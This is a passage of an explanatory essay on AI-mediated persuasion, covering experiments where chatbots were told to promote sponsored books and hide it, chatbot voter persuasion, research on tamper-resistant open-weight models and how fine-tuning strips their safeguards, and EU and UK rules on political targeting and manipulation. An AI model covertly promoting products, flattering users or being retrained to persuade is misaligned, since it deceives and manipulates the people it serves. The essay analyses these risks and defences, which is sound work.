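Covert persuasion is easier to study in shopping than in politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", and each participant used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows how accurate those guesses were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

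| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

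Chatting about books made little difference to participants' choices unless the researchers told the model to promote some of them. When they also told it to hide the promotion, its advantage over the search page fell by about half, but it still influenced many choices, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported any bias. Labels and a warning did not significantly weaken the chatbot's influence.

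The experiment didn't compare tailored with untailored recommendations, so it can't show how much learning each reader's tastes helped the chatbots. People also have much less at stake in choosing a novel than in changing a political opinion. Someone who wants a good thriller may be happy with any of several, but the fourth participant has a reason for opposing housing subsidies. The results are better evidence of how rarely people notice that an apparently neutral adviser has its own aim.

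Knowing about a message's persuasive aim may not protect people much. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the proportion of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political adverts tailored to personality. The adverts kept their persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

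### Whether the effects survive outside a survey

Persuasion is harder in an election than in a bookshop because many voters already have a firm preference. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that supported a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. The American candidates were exceptionally well known, so the chatbots may have had less to tell people. These experiments measured what voters said about the candidates, so they can't show how many votes would change.

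Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original persuasive effect remained a month after participants had talked with it. If the gain from tailoring fades at the same rate, it would shrink from 0.43 points to less than 0.2. Some effects may last longer. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects that lasted two months.

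A campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and the experiments don't show how it would do so. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who averaged seven exchanges even though they could stop after two without losing their fee. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting, but they had signed up for a study and set time aside for it. The researchers doubt that people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI in ordinary life. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reaches a similar conclusion about petitions. Its eight persuasion strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signatures, so getting people's attention may matter more than finding the perfect argument.

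A mediator may have an advantage unrelated to tailoring, because people who join a deliberation have already agreed to discuss the issue, read what the system writes and respond to it. They also expect the system to be neutral. The housing campaign could struggle to get the fourth participant to open a leaflet, while a converted mediator would have that person's attention for an hour. But the campaign would have to recruit people for every session, as the makers of the original systems did by paying them, which would limit how many it could reach.

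Businesses have an easier route, because many people already ask chatbots for advice on what to buy. Figures cited in the book experiment's paper suggest that 30–45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content in these conversations.

There is less evidence of comparable influence in politics. Hölbling and colleagues note that campaigns have experimented with AI-written messages to mobilise voters, but this doesn't show that the messages worked. One documented case of political slant from 2026 is X's "Explain this post" feature. Its users had asked only for context on a post, so the feature already had their attention and required no information about them.

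## Safeguards in training, access, participant data and law

A determined campaign could apparently retrain any open-weight model released so far. Developers can make retraining harder or keep the weights to themselves, organisers can limit what they do with participants' opinions, and some laws apply regardless of who owns the model. Each of these measures would stop some people, but few would stop a campaign that runs a model on its own computers.

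### Training a model to resist retraining

Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary safety training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive it, a property they call tamper resistance. These safeguards are meant to stop people who have already downloaded the model and can therefore ignore its maker's policies and switch off any filter that runs alongside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. The practical aim is to make harmful retraining take more effort than it is worth.

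Some defences against hostile fine-tuning scramble the network's internal activity when it processes harmful text. In others, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that it would still behave well after the same treatment. Research on these defences often reports that models withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of changes to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

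In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had published defences built in. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They graded the model's replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

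One defence lowered the worst score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Few developers would release a model after such a large drop. A larger model was no more resistant to one common attack in preliminary tests, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version.

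Defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for that attack, it cut the score of a small Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped a Llama model much less. Such a defence might protect a developer who turns a chatbot into a mediator using data that happens to contain a few bad examples, but a campaign that wanted to remove the safeguards would use a stronger attack.

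*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a newer defence that rehearses longer attacks. It records how far a simulated attack moves the weights, then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that movement:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is the recorded movement. L_safe measures how far the model is from giving safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so the method reuses each δ for many updates.

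The paper's main results are reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% in successful attacks on three benchmarks, compared with the next best method. All three come from tests with the collection of harmful training data against which the defence did best. With another collection, the attack success rate on the first benchmark fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The defence's inventors ran these tests themselves, mostly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and earlier defences have looked much weaker once outsiders tested them.

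Neither of these studies measured honesty. A developer could perhaps use the same approach to preserve a mediator's tendency to admit that it has no figures for local rents, by simulating attacks that train it to invent them, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from ever learning certain things by selecting its training data carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after someone modifies them.

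The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched a large body of training text for terms associated with dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text.

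The filtered models had little knowledge of the biology removed from their training data, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could easily run more. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology dataset from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that gathering good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

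Even this resistance may be weaker than it looked. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds, depending on how their weights represent the same calculation. Using little compute, they changed the strictly filtered model's weights without changing its answers. After brief fine-tuning, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

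Rosati and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite establish their conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. On questions held back from training, the changed filtered model still scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one, though the original gap was more than twice as large. They also ran each test only three times, for fewer than 300 steps. But the result means that a developer can't infer how long a model will resist tampering from how little it knows.

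#### Why persuasion is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn from only a small share of its training documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In their tests, models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In the studies they review, removing whole fields of science or engineering gave durable protection, while removing toxic text did not.

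Persuasion is more like a tendency than a body of facts. To keep a model from learning anything about it, a developer would have to remove advertisements, editorials, sermons, product reviews, courtroom speeches and most internet arguments from the training data. The resulting model would be a poor mediator, because a mediator has to understand why someone objects to, for example, housing subsidies before it can find wording that person will accept.

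A campaign would not lack data either. In the *Emergent Persuasion* experiment, about 1,000 harmless arguments were enough to make a model take sides more often, and any campaign can collect that many. A campaign could also put facts the model lacks, such as housing statistics, in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the relevant information.

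Nobody seems to have tested whether filtering training data can make a model worse at persuasion. Filtering might remove specialised material, such as manuals for fraudsters. But the most persuasive models in the political experiments persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, which people also want from a model that answers questions.

### Keeping the weights private

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, close accounts and replace it if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people download it more than three million times a month and keep their copies.

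Keeping a consensus model's weights private prevents outsiders from retraining it without the company's help. The company can still retrain it for persuasion, and a council or party that runs the service can steer it toward persuasion if it can edit the system prompt or the rule for choosing statements.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them access to its weights. The company can inspect the training data first, but Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved technical problem. A persuasion campaign would not need to disguise its data, which could be polite, accurate leaflets about housing that a filter for threats or weapons instructions would not flag.

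The company would learn more by testing the finished model. It could have the model write a statement for each of several divided groups and check whether it had started to favour one side. If it had, the company could refuse to run the model or try to repair it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences during or after fine-tuning require this sort of central control, so nobody can impose them on people who have downloaded a model.

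#### Releasing a model in stages

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding how to release a model based on what its most capable users could turn it into. They are from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They would have developers release low-risk models in full, give only vetted users access to riskier ones at first, and suspend release if a model crosses a "red line". The areas with red lines include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

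Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested the model in controlled conditions, then the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gives a developer time to find problems, but it offers no further control once the weights are public.

Another criterion in the framework is how much risk a release would add to what people can already do. Publishing a consensus model's generator would add little, since ordinary chatbots already write good persuasive messages. The personalised reward model is a better candidate for restriction.

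### Withholding the reward model

A developer could publish the generator and the aggregation rule but keep the reward model on a server. An organiser's computer would generate the candidate statements, send them to the server with the participants' opinions, and receive scores or a winner. Casper and colleagues use the term "split deployment" for dividing a model between the user's machine and the developer's.

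Someone could still copy the hidden part by training a model on the server's answers. With 16 candidates and five participants, each round reveals 80 scores, so a thousand rounds would reveal 80,000. The developer could limit requests or return only the winning statement, which reveals much less. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty of copying hidden parts depends on a model's size and design.

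Withholding the Habermas Machine's reward model would achieve little, because others could train a substitute on the data DeepMind has published. A reward model that predicts changes of mind, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained, would be more worth protecting.

#### Why citizens might want it open

Secrecy is a particular problem for this component because its output is used as each participant's vote in the simulated election. If it misinterprets people who write in non-standard English, their views will count for less, and they will have no way of knowing. Tessler and colleagues argue that the unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output, and that trust will require clear explanations of how the system works and evidence that it treats people fairly.

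Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders look for bias and check a developer's claims. Open weights also let an organiser run a model on local machines, so a council could hold a deliberation without sending its residents' political opinions to a technology company. A split deployment would lose that advantage, because the reward model needs the opinions as input.

Even so, participants can't tell from published weights whether the organiser is using the published model. Casper and colleagues describe techniques for tracing where a model came from and for proving how a developer trained it. These could expose a swapped or retrained model, but an organiser could keep the original weights and add a slanted system prompt.

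Participants could check the results more easily if small groups wrote statements that were then combined in stages. Tessler and colleagues suggest a way of doing this for 1,000 residents. A hundred virtual tables of ten people would each agree on a statement, and the system would look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, then across the ten clusters. Residents could compare their table's statement with what they had said and trace it through the later stages. An organiser who wanted to insert support for housing subsidies would have to do so at a stage where somebody might notice.

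The best compromise for a public deliberation is probably to publish the prompts, the aggregation rule and the reward model's accuracy for different groups, let participants see and correct the predictions about themselves, and give independent auditors full access to the weights. A developer could then reasonably keep the reward model off public download sites, especially if it was trained on data about changes of opinion.

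### What participants give away

The opinions people write for a mediator form a profile of them. A paragraph about housing may suggest how someone votes, whether they have a job and what they worry about. The Habermas Machine also collects each participant's rankings of several statements and criticism of the winning one. Tessler and colleagues note that people may be more open about their true feelings when they deal only with the machine, because it won't judge them and need not attach their names to their views. That openness helps mediation but makes the records more sensitive.

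A campaign could use the records to find likely opponents, which the persuasion experiments suggest is more valuable than tailoring the wording. It could also combine these records with those of many other people to train its own reward model.

#### Consent and reuse

Agreeing to help a group find common ground does not mean agreeing to help a campaign. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart give political opinions special protection, so an organisation needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. It must also say why it is collecting personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, although the rules are looser for scientific research.

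A single checkbox at the start of a session is therefore a poor way to get consent. An organiser could ask separately for permission to keep someone's opinion after the session, to train future models on it and to publish it. People should be able to refuse all of these and still take part, since otherwise only those who don't mind the reuse would have a say.

People who suspect a campaign will read their answers may also stop answering honestly. Tessler and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine relies on participants answering sincerely, and that a group statement based on strategic answers may not reflect the group's real common ground. They leave open how to protect participants' privacy, how to keep the system secure and who should be responsible for running it.

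#### Deletion and publication

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent and often have a right to have their data erased. A reward model trained on a participant's paragraph may retain some of its influence even after the paragraph is deleted from the database. The European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

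Training a model to forget is not yet dependable. Tse and colleagues report that current techniques have hidden hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Retraining the reward model without the person's data would be more reliable, and is at least conceivable for a model as small as the Habermas Machine's, particularly if the organiser handles many requests together.

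Publishing participants' data is much harder to reverse, because copies held elsewhere would remain even if a participant persuaded DeepMind to delete a contribution. Tessler and colleagues give a public address for the Habermas Machine's questions and deliberation data. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a page on an unrelated website, describes files containing participants' comparisons of statements and their final rankings, and refers readers to the original publication for the licence terms.

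The release lets other researchers check the published findings and build fairer reward models. The risk to the original participants may be modest, since they took part in a study and came from all over the UK. The risk would be greater for a deliberation in one small town, where neighbours might recognise someone from a paragraph that mentions a job, a disabled child and a dispute over a particular building site, even without a name. An organiser there could publish the questions and overall results, and let approved researchers work with the full text on a secure computer under a contract that bans campaigning.

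### The law on political targeting

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising is the law that most closely fits a consensus model retrained for persuasion. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and covers messages from political parties and candidates, as well as those designed to influence an election, a referendum or a piece of legislation. A campaign for housing subsidies in an EU country could therefore be covered even if it supported no party.

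The regulation sets three conditions, all required, for using personal data to target political advertisements online. The organisation responsible must have collected the data from the person concerned, that person must have consented explicitly and separately to its use for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling based on specially protected data such as political opinions. Consent therefore cannot make such profiling lawful.

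The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. A personalised reward model predicts someone's reaction from a written political opinion, so using one to choose which advertisement that person receives would very probably break the rule. Buying a mediator's old records would also fail the condition on collection.

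The regulation has gaps. It exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, as well as some newsletters that parties and non-profit bodies send to members and subscribers. It was also written with advertisements in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that starts a neutral conversation and gradually begins to argue. A campaign that sent everyone the same false message would not break the targeting rules.

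The housing campaign in this example is British, so the regulation would not cover messages it sent only to people in Britain. The campaign would still have to comply with British data protection law. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows registered political parties to process data about people's political opinions for their political activities, subject to safeguards. A housing charity or pressure group cannot rely on that provision and would usually need explicit consent.

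### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

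This is much narrower than the definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues and from Akbulut and colleagues, which depend on how the influence works and don't require significant harm. If the campaign invented a statistic and the fourth participant signed a petition because of it, that could be manipulation under both definitions, but a regulator would struggle to show that the signature had caused significant harm. A chatbot that deceived someone into giving away their savings would be a clearer case of such harm.

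The European Commission's guidelines on the ban confirm that it does not apply to lawful persuasion. An honest campaign that tailored its arguments to the reader would therefore be unlikely to violate it.

The Act also classes as high-risk those systems intended to influence how people vote, if people see their output directly. That category could include a converted mediator that argued for a candidate, but its main duties do not yet apply. A system used in an issue campaign would be harder to fit into the category unless the campaign was trying to affect an election or referendum.

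#### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its definition of manipulation includes persuasion and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are compulsory under the AI Act.

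Those duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number at six times the parameters times the tokens in the training data. For Chinchilla, the model behind both of DeepMind's consensus systems, this gives

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(1.4\times10^{12})\approx5.9\times10^{23}$$

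That is about 6% of the threshold. A consensus model can therefore outperform human mediators and still be far too small for the code's rules on manipulation to apply.

Fine-tuning a model would rarely give a campaign the legal duties of a developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model on a few thousand conversations would use a tiny fraction of that.

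### Company policies

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when its models become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold suits a model that might destabilise a country, so a system that shifted a few thousand people's views on housing policy by several points would fall well below it.

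Rules for customers cover smaller campaigns, but they differ between companies. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, which would rule out the housing campaign even if all its claims were true. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 to allow some campaign content, but it still prohibits deception and the targeting of voters.

Both companies can suspend a customer who breaks these rules, but neither policy applies to someone who runs another company's open-weight model at home. That model's licence may restrict its use. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, for example, forbid using it to deceive people, including by spreading disinformation. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5 7B, the model used in the *Emergent Persuasion* experiment, under a standard open-source licence with no rule against persuasion.

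### What binds a campaign with its own model

| Rule | Does it bind a campaign running an open-weight model privately? |
|---|---|
| EU rules on political targeting | Yes, for online political advertising aimed at people in the EU |
| EU and British data protection law | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Yes, if it operates in the EU or uses the model's output there |
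| EU code of practice | No, it concerns developers of the most powerful models |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | No, it is an internal policy for Google's models |
| Providers' usage policies | Only if it also uses the provider's service |
| The model's licence | Yes, but some licences don't restrict persuasion |

"Privately" here means on the campaign's own computers. The AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and data protection law has a similar exemption for household activities. An organised campaign would not qualify for either exemption.

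The laws that do apply can be enforced only if someone discovers the breach. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that AI systems hold too many conversations for people to review, and if a model is run privately, no provider could even try. But recipients can use the GDPR or its British counterpart to ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and where it got the data. If the fourth participant received a message that answered their objections suspiciously well, such a request could reveal that the campaign had their paragraph from the deliberation.
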